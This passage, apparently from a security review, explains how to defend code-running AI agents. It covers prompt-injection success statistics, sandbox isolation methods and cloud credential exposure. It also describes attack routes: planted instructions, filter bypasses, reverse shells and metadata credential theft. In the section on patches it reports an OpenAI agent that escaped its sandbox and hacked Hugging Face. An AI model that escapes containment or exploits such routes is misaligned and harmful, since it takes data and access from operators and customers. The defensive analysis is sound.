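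Anthropic's models have improved since. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces July 2026 figures showing that a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For coding agents facing attacks that adapt to the model, Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of a 0.41% success rate against the models it released in June, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's next release, reports a further improvement.

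The most recent comparison of open-weight models (those anyone can download) is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). It covers 11 models, each of which faced the same planted message in 949 episodes of one test and 560 of another. In the first test, the message never worked on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3, but it worked 3.1% of the time on Reflection's own model, Beam, and 43.4% of the time on Inkling 1T. Reflection then added a short policy to the operator's prompt, instructing the agent to treat tool output as data and ignore any instructions in it. Inkling's rate fell to 1.1%, and it completed just as many ordinary tasks as before.

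The planted message was very effective for a few sentences of text, but it was the same throughout. Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario and adjust its approach. Individual attempts rarely worked, but at least one succeeded in most of the scenarios.

A single score per model also hides large differences between settings. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), which searched for effective wording, attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded 37.0% of the time in email tasks, 7.4% in GitHub tasks and never in Slack tasks. An agent can also resist a planted instruction but fail at its job. *INFUSE* (2026) found that planted text took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4% of attacked runs, while the model's score for useful work dropped from 75.0% to 52.6%.

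### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this comes to about 63%. After 500 attempts it is above 99%.

By the same formula, a model-level defence that keeps the chance of any success below 1% over 1,000 attempts needs a *p* of about 0.001%. Testers would struggle to confirm a rate that low. As a rule of thumb, after *N* independent failures in a row they can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*N*, so they would need about 300,000 consecutive failures against one model. The entire competition produced fewer attempts than that, spread over 13 models. The best result in Reflection's test, zero successes in 949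 episodes, is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, and it applies only to the one message used in those episodes.

Real attempts are not independent, and Gray Swan's results at different numbers of attempts show how far off the formula can be. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the two later models come from Schneier. The two sources may report different tests, so each row compares a model only with the formula.

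| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured values are lower, most likely because some targets are much harder than others. If half of all scenarios are impossible to break and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average is still 1% per attempt. But at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario succeeds only about 43% of the time, because repeated attempts on the impossible half always fail. Any variation of this kind lowers the result below what the formula predicts. This helps defenders somewhat, but a 63% success rate is still high.

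Other kinds of dependence favour the attacker, who can learn from failures and improve later attempts. In the competition, successes against several models began to climb faster after thousands of attempts, possibly because participants had found a working strategy and reused it. One template, which presents the task as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can also practise away from the target. IBM's GitHub assistant was open to anyone, so an attacker could have refined an attack over a hundred attempts on a practice repository before trying it on the real one.

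Many copies of one agent can also fail at the same time if they all read the same planted sentence. Planted text can also persist across sessions. In one example from *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 found a planted rule in one of its own configuration files and refused to follow it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it. The rule was therefore still there in later sessions, and each one gave the attacker another chance with no extra work.

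### What model-level defences are worth

Filters and training are still useful. Most attackers copy a known message into many web pages or issues and hope that some agent obeys, rather than running a 200-attempt search against a particular company. Reflection's results suggest that a good current model, or a weaker one with a sensible prompt, defeats nearly all attacks of that kind. If each of *n* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of successes is *n* × *p* whether or not the attempts are independent, so cutting *p* to a tenth cuts the expected number of incidents to a tenth.

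Determined attackers also need more time and risk more exposure. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), 5.6% of 14,560 attacked runs succeeded fully and 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. An operator who records and reads refusals gets roughly twelve warnings for each full success, if the attacker practises on the operator's system rather than a private copy.

Combining defences probably helps further. According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Boris Cherny of Anthropic reported that the attack success rate "drops to ~0" when Opus 5 runs with injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode. There is no reason to doubt this result for the attacks Anthropic tried, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to a defence have already broken several defences for which a 0% success rate was once reported.

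The layers around the interpreter therefore have to work even when the code is hostile and no filter has detected the attack. They also can't rely on the agent's account of what it did, since thousands of attacks in the competition succeeded while the final reply looked normal. And they should allow for many copies of an agent failing on the same day. If outsiders plant 10,000 hostile documents and 0.1% of them work, the shop can expect ten successful attacks. A better model might reduce that to one, but the damage from that attack would still depend on what the generated code can reach from the machine it runs on.

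## Isolating the machine where generated code runs

If an attack on the shop's billing agent gets past the model and its filters, a hostile script runs on one of the shop's machines. The damage then depends first on the isolation boundary, the mechanism that separates generated code from the host (the machine it runs on) and from other workloads. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent as an attacker with full control of everything inside the boundary, whether planted text or the model's own mistake made it hostile.

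A program needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, for almost everything beyond pure calculation. To open a file, start another program or send data, it makes a request to the kernel called a system call. Linux has several hundred kinds of system call, and a bug in the handling of one of them can let a program take over the machine. The *Security Model* documentation for gVisor, an isolation tool from Google, describes the use of such bugs as the most common form of exploit. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the generated code can reach.

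### Rules on an ordinary process

The lightest method runs the code as an ordinary process on the host, under rules that the host's kernel enforces. On Linux, seccomp limits which system calls a process can make, and Landlock limits which files and network ports it can use. A program can apply Landlock without administrator rights. AppArmor and SELinux also restrict what programs can access, but an administrator sets their rules for the whole machine. Prasakis places the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini among the products that use process rules or language runtimes rather than a separate kernel.

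Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, combine seccomp and Landlock in a tool for developers' own computers, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute next to the developer's source code and keys. Sandlock starts each command as follows:

1. It creates a child process, which waits before running any of the agent's code.
2. It gives the kernel the fixed rules for that process. Landlock receives the permitted folders and ports, and seccomp receives a list of forbidden system calls plus a short list of calls that need a decision at the time.
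3. It connects a supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox, and only then lets the generated code start.
4. The kernel applies the fixed rules itself. When the code makes a call from the short list, the kernel pauses it and the supervisor decides.

Sandlock divides the work this way because the operator can say in advance which folders a script may read, but Sandlock can't apply a rule about particular internet hosts until the script supplies an address. A script could supply a permitted address and replace it after the check, so the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection itself.

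The supervisor can also tighten the rules while the code runs. For example, installing packages needs the network, but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a hint, because hostile code can rename or rewrite a tool. The lists of approved commands in IBM's test had a similar weakness. In Sandlock, the kernel still enforces its rules if the supervisor misidentifies a program.

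Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a Linux computer with a laptop processor. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds, of which Sandlock added about 5. The same command took about 44 times as long in Docker, the best-known container software. They also tested Redis, a database that depends heavily on the speed of system calls because it does little work per request. Redis ran as fast under Sandlock as without it, and at about 76% of that speed in Docker.

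The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which add almost no overhead, so it barely measures the supervisor's effect on speed. When the supervisor had to check every message between two small programs, the typical round-trip time rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. This would hardly slow an agent down, because a single call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

Sandlock also passed ten checks of its rules, such as blocking reads from a forbidden folder and stopping a program that exceeded its memory limit. Each check was a single, predictable attempt, so the results confirm that the rules work as intended but not that Sandlock would withstand a skilled attacker. The generated code still makes system calls to the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and have to trust the supervisor.

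### Containers and gVisor

A container gives a program its own files, processes and network settings, and usually limits its memory and processor time. It starts from an image, a package of the files and libraries the program needs. Containers suit agents well because generated code can install or delete software without touching the host's files. But a container is a group of ordinary processes using the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, points out that a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) considers standard containers too weak for generated code and recommends gVisor or a lightweight virtual machine.

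gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the code and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that carries out system calls itself and never passes one straight through. When a script reads a file, the Sentry may have to ask the host for the data, but it makes its own request from a short list of permitted calls. Depending on the configuration, it cannot open files or create network connections on the host at all. To reach the host's kernel, an attacker would normally need a bug in the Sentry and then a second bug behind one of those few calls. gVisor's developers wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors, and they continuously test it with unexpected input.

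How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. Calculations and memory access run at full speed, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, while programs that make many system calls slow down. The payments company Ant Group measured an overhead of about 800 nanoseconds for intercepting a call, compared with about 70 for an ordinary system call (gVisor, 2021). A script that made a million calls would lose most of a second at that rate.

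Isolation rarely slows agents noticeably, because they spend much of their time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower. Each model call took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

Compatibility is a bigger worry, because the Sentry has to reproduce Linux's behaviour closely enough to run any program an agent might use. In an April 2026 article for gVisor, Tencent engineers reported running each of 74,379 coding tasks both in an ordinary container and under gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% in ordinary containers, and under gVisor it rose from 85.18% to 86.91% after fixes. One bug they found had made an idle terminal program use almost a whole processor core. Tencent now runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents, so the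 remaining differences evidently don't matter much for coding work.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine (VM) gives each workload its own complete kernel, running on simulated hardware. Traditional VMs start slowly and use a lot of memory, largely because they simulate so many devices. A microVM leaves most of them out. Firecracker, which AWS developed to run customers' code, simulates a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. *Firecracker* (2020) reports that each Firecracker VM adds about 3 MB of memory, compared with 131 MB for the older program QEMU, and names slow disk access as the main weakness at the time.

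A script that takes over the kernel inside a microVM still controls only that microVM. To reach the host, it would also have to compromise the virtual machine monitor (the program on the host that simulates its virtual devices) or the part of the host's kernel that supports VMs. Prasakis prefers microVMs for this reason.

gVisor's documentation is more sceptical. It says that code for simulating devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the monitor often runs on the host without a sandbox of its own. gVisor competes with microVMs, but the objection is a fair one. Firecracker's designers dealt with the second problem by adding a wrapper, called the jailer, that confines the monitor before the guest system starts. Neither method gives much protection against flaws in the processor itself, which can let one program infer another's data, because all the workloads on a machine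 share the hardware.

The choice between gVisor and microVMs often depends on cost. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary cloud VMs, whereas microVMs would have required whole physical servers.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact code format, originally for browsers. A WebAssembly program runs in its own block of memory and can affect the outside world only through functions that the host supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the program can't open any. *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components* (2026) calls the supplied functions capabilities, and they work much like Hardy's tickets. For the isolation to hold, both these functions and the runtime (the software that runs the WebAssembly code) have to be free of bugs.

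NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* uses the format to move generated code off the server. The server sends the code to the user's browser, where Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, runs it and draws the requested chart. A hostile script would run inside that browser's sandbox, where it can't directly reach the server or other users' work. This works well for charts, but it wouldn't suit a script that has to query the shop's internal database. Pyodide can also call the web page's own functions, so developers should keep it on a page without the user's login session.

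On the server, WebAssembly protects against only the code that runs inside it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined IronClaw, a security-focused agent that runs tools in WebAssembly and limits them to one folder and a list of approved web addresses. These limits don't apply to tools that IronClaw reaches through a separate server. Pirch and colleagues conclude that such a sandbox is incomplete if a tool can start an unrestricted shell or use an unfiltered channel.

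| Method | What the code shares with the host | What must be free of bugs | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules (Sandlock) | The whole kernel, except for blocked calls | The host's kernel and the supervisor | About 6 ms (Wang and Zheng) |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | The host's kernel and the container software | About 260 ms (Wang and Zheng) |
| gVisor | A short list of kernel calls, made by the Sentry | The Sentry, then the calls it can make | About 200 ms (listed by Wang and Zheng, who did not benchmark it) |
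| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hardware and a few simulated devices | The monitor and the kernel's support for VMs | 100–150 ms (*Firecracker*) |
| WebAssembly | The runtime and the functions it supplies | The runtime and those functions | Short, depending on the runtime |

### Sandlock and a microVM on the same job

Suppose the billing agent runs 30 short scripts while it handles one complaint. Sandlock would add 0.15 seconds, at 5 ms per script. Starting a new microVM for each script would add about 4 seconds, at the 125 ms that AWS gives as Firecracker's upper limit. But the agent could start one microVM and keep it for the whole complaint, which would take no longer than Sandlock's 30 starts. The model calls between scripts would take 15 to 90 seconds at the rates in *Caging the Agents*. Speed is therefore a weak reason for the shop to choose Sandlock's lighter boundary, though these figures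 come from different machines and exclude package loading time.

The security difference is larger. If a customer's spreadsheet leads to a script that exploits a flaw in Linux, the script can take over the host under Sandlock, along with every other customer's job on it. In a microVM, the same flaw gives the script control of a virtual machine holding one customer's complaint. Wang and Zheng agree that a microVM is the right choice when potentially hostile users share a machine. The shop could still run Sandlock inside the microVM to give each script narrower permissions than the task as a whole.

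The tradeoff is different on a developer's laptop. There is one user, there may be no administrator to set up VMs, and the most likely alternative is no sandbox at all. A sandbox that people find too awkward to turn on gives no protection. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, though this figure is only a rough indication because most respondents came from Prasakis's own professional and university circles.

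### One environment for each task

Even a strong boundary does not separate two customers if one customer's files remain in the sandbox when the other's script runs. This could happen on the agent-building platform that IBM tested. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends creating a separate sandbox for each session and destroying it afterwards, which also removes any hostile program that a script left running.

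New environments have to start quickly, and setting up the software inside them is usually the slow part. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, timed a container whose code needed three large Python packages. With no copy of the image on the host, the container took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Keeping one large image on the host avoids the download, but loading a single package from it still took 1 to 7 seconds. Restoring a snapshot (a copy of the memory saved just after the package had loaded) took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

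Security engineers prefer minimal images, because every program in the image is a tool that a hostile script can use. But operators often can't tell what the agent will need. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent loaded new packages after its first step, since it chose each step after seeing the result of the last. Readie's answer is to keep a collection of small snapshots and pick the one with the lowest expected start-up time:

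*T* = *t*₀ + *α* × (size of the snapshot) + (time to load the packages it lacks).

On the test machine, restoring a snapshot took a fixed 0.32 seconds (*t*₀) plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte (*α*), or about 0.63 seconds for a 100 MB snapshot. A snapshot with more packages leaves less to load afterwards but takes longer to restore, even if the script never uses some of those packages. Readie then clones a container from the snapshot, runs the script and destroys the container. With the same amount of storage, it started 3 to 22 times faster than existing approaches.

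Some earlier systems saved time by letting different requests share live memory, but Sivaraman and colleagues note that this can weaken isolation. Separate clones avoid this problem. However, each clone starts with everything that was in memory when the operator made the snapshot, so operators have to make the snapshot before loading any password or customer data.

Saved work can also carry over into what should be a clean environment. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* documentation, its agent-building software reuses a running sandbox if the application supplies one, resumes from saved state if not, and creates a new sandbox only if there is nothing to resume. This is useful for a job that pauses overnight for a manager's approval, but an operator who wants a clean environment for each customer has to make sure that the application doesn't pass on an old one. OpenAI also advises developers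 to mount only the files the agent needs and to mark secrets as temporary so that they aren't stored in saved workspaces.

Finally, each environment needs limits on memory, processor time, running time and the number of processes, or one script could use up the resources the others need. On Linux, the kernel's control groups (cgroups) usually enforce the limits on memory, processor time and processes, and gVisor relies on them. Sandlock doesn't use cgroups because they normally require administrator rights. Its supervisor counts new processes and the memory a program requests, and slows the program by repeatedly pausing it. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy code but recommend cgroups against a program that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

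### Keeping the control loop outside

The simplest design runs an agent's control loop, the part of the framework that calls the model and dispatches its tool requests, in the same container as the generated code. Pirch and colleagues found a similar arrangement in many OpenClaw-type personal agents, where the model's requests, the tools, the memory and the file access all have the same privileges. Generated code in the same environment may be able to read the loop's credentials, change its program or edit its records. A stronger container around both would protect the host but not the loop.

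Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted agent service originally kept its control loop and access tokens in the same container as the generated code. A prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment to expose the tokens, which an attacker could then use to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. The engineers considered narrowing what each token allowed, but this would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. Instead, they moved the control loop out of the container and made the tokens unreachable from inside it.

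The loop now treats the container like any other tool, sending it a command and receiving text in return. If the container dies, the loop reports an error to the model and can start a new one. The session's log is also outside the container, so generated code can't rewrite the record of what it did. If the loop crashes, a new one can resume from the log.

The redesign also made the service faster, because sessions no longer wait for a container they may never need. The median delay before the model's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile delay fell by over 90%. But the engineers had to build and maintain a connection between services to replace what had been a direct file operation.

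OpenAI recommends the same separation and describes a shared environment as convenient for prototypes. But the separation doesn't make the container's output trustworthy. A hostile script can leave files that someone later trusts, or return text containing new instructions, which the loop then adds to the model's context. The loop should therefore treat everything the container returns as untrusted input.

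### Patches and layers

All these boundaries are software, and researchers keep finding flaws in them. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared how quickly several sandbox products receive fixes. When researchers reported a flaw privately before it became public, the developers of the underlying isolation software typically had a fix ready on the day of disclosure. The products built on that software took from 0 to more than 471 days to adopt fixes, and for some products outsiders could not determine the delay. A company that rents a sandbox should therefore ask how soon its supplier installs security updates, as well as which isolation method it uses.

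*AI Code Sandboxes* found no product that combined a microVM with continuous public testing of the kind gVisor's developers do. When a product has had neither such testing nor academic study, a lack of published flaws is weak evidence of safety, because the product may be very secure or simply unexamined.

Capable agents may also find flaws without an outside attacker. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that got out of its sandbox and inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This is a good reason to put one boundary inside another, so that a single flaw is not enough for an agent to escape. Anthropic combines a virtual machine layer, seccomp and gVisor across its products and has called them "dependable", according to gVisor.

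### What code can do without escaping

gVisor's documentation warns that "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture", and its performance guide gives a helpful example. Putting a trusted database in a sandbox may bring little benefit, because the users' data is inside the sandbox too, and an attacker who takes over the database has no need to break out.

The billing agent has the same problem. Its script needs the invoice database, so the shop gives it a credential and a network connection. Even inside a flawless microVM, a hostile script can read that credential and request every invoice it covers. The microVM doesn't block these requests because it is designed to protect the host, and a database query doesn't harm the host.

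Stronger isolation would have made little difference to the most serious finding in IBM's test of the GitHub assistant. The testers reached the stored repositories over a connection the container already had, and they could have read the same files from a microVM with the same access.

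## The credentials that generated code can use

A script that the billing agent writes needs a credential to read an invoice, so the shop has to supply one. Cloud platforms usually supply credentials through the metadata service, which any program on the machine can query. A hostile script can therefore get the credentials too and do whatever their role permits.

### How a role reaches a script

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for building and hosting agents, runs generated code in Firecracker microVMs. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, by a security company, describes how a program there gets its credentials:

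1. The operator creates a code interpreter and attaches an execution role, the service identity that code in the microVM will use.
2. AgentCore temporarily takes on this role and receives short-term credentials for it.
3. AgentCore makes the credentials available through the microVM's own metadata service.
4. A program inside the microVM gets a session token from the metadata service and uses it to fetch the credentials.
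5. The program signs its requests to AWS services with them. Each service checks the signature and the role's permissions, but not which program made the request.

This was safe for the shop's old invoice service because the reviewed program was the only one on its machine. In a code interpreter, the program making the request may be a script that the model wrote seconds earlier, after reading a stranger's spreadsheet.

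The credentials are also text, so they work on other machines. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes a test of an AgentCore interpreter in a mode that AWS advertised as having no external network access. Code inside could reach Amazon's storage service but not the other AWS service that the researchers tried. They read the role's credentials in the interpreter's output and used them on their own computer to call the second service successfully. An outsider steering an agent would not normally see that output and would need another way to get the credentials, such as the agent's reply to a customer.

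AWS had tried to prevent this by rejecting code that contained the metadata service's address. The researchers got past the filter by writing the address differently, much as IBM's testers got past a list of approved commands. AWS told the researchers that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting the role. It then published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials".

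### A sandbox that held

The microVM does little to help once hostile code can use a role's credentials, as two flaws that AWS fixed in 2026 show. Both were in the Python software development kit (SDK) that developers use to call AgentCore. One of the SDK's functions installs software packages in a code interpreter by building an operating-system command from the packages' names, so an attacker who controlled a name could change the command.

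The SDK originally checked names against an incomplete list of forbidden characters. Version 1.6.1 fixed this, according to AWS's June bulletin, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026). BeyondTrust then found a way around the stricter check that replaced the list. Version 1.18.1 fixed this second flaw, according to *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), a July record from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that BeyondTrust ran commands inside the sandbox and read the role's temporary credentials without breaking the Firecracker isolation. The attack needed an attacker's text to reach the installation function, a vulnerable SDK version, and an interpreter with a role attached. The text could come from a user, content an agent processed, or a list of required packages in an untrusted repository.

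An agent that runs generated code can expose its credentials even if the SDK has no flaw, because planted text can lead the model to write a script that reads them directly. Updating the SDK protects applications that only pass package names to it, but the shop's billing agent would still be exposed as long as its interpreter had a role attached.

AgentCore lets the shop leave the role out. BeyondTrust explains that a role is optional for the Code Interpreter and the hosted browser. But Runtime, which hosts the agent's own program, and Harness, a ready-made control loop built on Runtime, require one. If the shop ran generated code inside Runtime next to the agent, scripts would always have access to credentials.

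### What the default identities could reach

How much an attacker can do with stolen credentials depends on the role's permissions, and many operators accept the defaults. Two research teams examined the default identity in Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for hosting agents. Google attached a service agent, an account it creates and manages so its service can work inside a customer's cloud project, to each deployed agent.

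*Double Agents*, by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test agent with a tool that fetched these credentials from the metadata service. The credentials let the researchers read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Buckets are top-level containers for files, which might include a company's invoices or backups.

The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own resources. The researchers downloaded software images from private repositories that ordinary customer accounts couldn't open. They also found deployment files that named another restricted bucket, which they couldn't open. The machine's default settings, which customers couldn't change, allowed tokens to be used for requests to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. Reading mail would have required a further permission that Google does not grant by default, so mailboxes were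 not exposed.

In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of XM Cyber, another security company, reached the same identity but started from an account that could update a deployed agent and had no storage permissions. They updated the agent with a currency-conversion tool that contained a hidden reverse shell. When a query triggered the tool, they got access to the machine and its credentials, which let them read all chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and the storage buckets. They call this a confused deputy attack because an account with few permissions gained many more through Google's service.

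Google told XM Cyber that the service was "working as intended", though it forwarded the report to its product team. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the default with their own service account. It also confirmed that the service agent cannot alter the production images. Google has since changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original demonstration may no longer work.

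Both teams installed the hostile code themselves, as developers of the agent, so neither test shows that text from an outsider could have introduced it. The tests do show what any code running in that environment could obtain. If an agent had a tool that ran generated code there, an attacker would have a way to introduce hostile code.

AgentCore had a similar problem in its starter toolkit, which creates a role for developers who don't write their own. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* named the result "Agent God Mode". According to zabuqasem's summary of the paper, the default role let any agent read and change the memory of every other agent in the account. Particle News reports that BeyondTrust also found that the role could read all files in Amazon's storage service and had full access to Secrets Manager, where companies keep passwords and keys. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026)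 demonstrated attacks on the same role in June.

The role could also run code in every code interpreter in the account. An interpreter acts under its own role, so a steered agent with modest permissions could send a script to a more privileged interpreter and use that interpreter's permissions. An operator assessing what an agent can access has to include every role the agent can get another service to use and any passwords the agent can read.

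### Removing and narrowing the role

The simplest remedy is to give generated code no role if it doesn't need one. BeyondTrust recommends this for interpreters and browsers that never call AWS services. It can also work for jobs that use internal data. The billing agent's control loop, which runs outside the sandbox, could fetch the disputed invoice and put it in the sandbox as a file. The script could then compare it with the customer's spreadsheet without database access. This works when the shop knows in advance which records the job needs, but not when the script has to search for them.

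If the script needs cloud access, the operator can create a dedicated identity for it. The sample policy in AWS's credentials guide permits only reading and writing files in one named bucket, and Google's advice to use a custom service account serves the same purpose. A narrower role would have kept Unit 42 out of the other buckets. But if the permitted bucket holds every customer's invoices, the script can still read them all.

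AWS also advises that the role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the agent. This is a good rule for an agent used by one team whose members have the same access, but it can't work for a role shared across customers. No invoice is open to all of them, so a role limited to what every customer may read would cover little more than the price list.

Trend Micro recommends configuring AgentCore Runtime to require a session token for metadata requests. As on other cloud machines, this hinders forged requests but not code already running in the environment. BeyondTrust also obtained a token through AgentCore's hosted browser. An ordinary web page couldn't have sent the required type of request, but the software controlling the browser could modify its outgoing requests.

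Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends blocking the metadata service entirely for tasks that don't need it. This stops generated code from reaching the service if the block is set somewhere the code can't change it.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a credential, but it would have to be very short to prevent the first use. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who left decoy keys in 300 published software images. In the first round of 100 images, bots used the AWS keys after a median of 51 seconds. They used 93% of the keys within five minutes and all of them within 15, so a 15-minute lifetime would have prevented none of these first uses. A hostile script can be faster because it doesn't have to find the key first.

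A short lifetime does help when thieves wait before using a key. Bots tested the decoy OpenAI keys soon after publication and then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last image was published, somebody emptied one account in less than a day, which they could not have done with an expired key. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that thieves resell working keys and that the buyers use them later.

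Narrow permissions worked well in the same experiment, where nobody used any of the restricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys to run a model. But these thieves wanted free computing and could easily move on to another key. A key limited to invoices would still be useful to an attacker who wants the shop's invoices.

### Three sets of permissions

The shop can go further by letting the agent act for one customer at a time. Goel recommends tokens that give the agent the user's authority and no more, much like the tickets in Google's BeyondProd. Goel adds that the tokens preserve a clear audit trail but require extra infrastructure to manage them.

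AWS sells such a service for agents, called AgentCore Identity. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity on Amazon ECS*, a repost of an AWS article, describes a version based on OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" pages. The user signs in to the service that holds the data and approves the agent's access, and that service issues a token tied to the user's account. This version also includes session binding, which checks that the person who approved the access is the one whose session requested it. Without that check, an attacker might trick someone else into approving access for the attacker's session.

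Delegation alone can still give the agent too much, because a user can usually do many things that have nothing to do with the present job. The permissions should therefore satisfy a stricter rule:

permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's permissions.

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so an action is allowed only if it is in all three sets. Suppose the shop has 40,000 customers with 12 monthly invoices each, and one customer disputes the March invoice. The agent's role covers all invoices and notes on complaints. The shop has also defined a task called "disputed March invoice", which covers March invoices and notes but doesn't name a customer.

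| Action | Agent | Customer | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this customer's March invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read this customer's other 11 invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read other customers' March invoices | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Change this customer's delivery address | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Add a note to this complaint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

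If the spreadsheet causes the agent to write a hostile script, the agent's role alone would let the script read 480,000 invoices. Requiring that the customer's permissions also allow access reduces this to 12, and requiring the same of the task's permissions reduces it to one. If only the agent's and task's permissions were checked, the script could read 40,000. The script can still misuse the access it has left, for example by adding a false note to the complaint.

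A component outside the model has to choose the task before the model reads any outside text. Otherwise, planted text could cause the model to request a broader task. The shop could have customers select the disputed invoice from a menu. Some legitimate jobs will fail under this restriction. If the mistake in March began with a payment in February, the agent will need the February invoice, and the customer or an employee will have to approve the extra access. Goel likewise warns that narrow tokens can complicate workflows.

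The user's permissions give less protection when someone else wrote the text. Suppose an employee with access to every invoice asks the agent to handle the complaint. Limiting the agent to the employee's permissions still leaves it access to all 480,000 invoices, and the task as defined reduces that only to the 40,000 from March. For employees, the shop would also have to name the customer in the task. An agent that runs overnight with no user present has the same problem.

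IBM's GitHub test was a case of this kind, because a stranger wrote the issue and the repository's owner tagged it. Tokens limited to the owner's permissions would have prevented the assistant from opening other people's repositories in storage, but they wouldn't have protected the owner's code from the stranger's issue.

### Keeping the secret outside the sandbox

A script can't steal a secret that never enters its environment. A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the secrets and attaches them to approved requests. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, includes one. Docker's *Manage credentials* and Lens' *Credential Bindings*, which describes a similar product, explain how a request passes through such a broker:

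1. The developer stores the real key on the host, where code in the sandbox can't read it.
2. Code in the sandbox sends a request to an outside service. In Docker's version, the request carries a placeholder instead of the key.
3. A proxy on the host intercepts the request and compares its destination with the approved ones.
4. If the destination matches, the proxy opens the encrypted connection, inserts the real key and forwards the request.

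Checking the destination matters as much as hiding the key. In November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in its broker, which recorded the approved destinations but did not enforce them. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, had found that the flaw affected third-party kits, which are ready-made agent configurations that developers download. A kit specifies which services the agent uses and where the proxy should send each key.

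When a developer approved a kit, Docker Sandboxes saved the service's name and the approved web addresses. For later requests, the proxy checked only that the service had been approved, then sent the key to whatever address the current version of the kit specified. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a test in which Kennedy approved a kit that could send an Anthropic key only to Anthropic, then replaced it with a version that named a test server. The next sandbox started without a new prompt, and the proxy sent a dummy key to that server.

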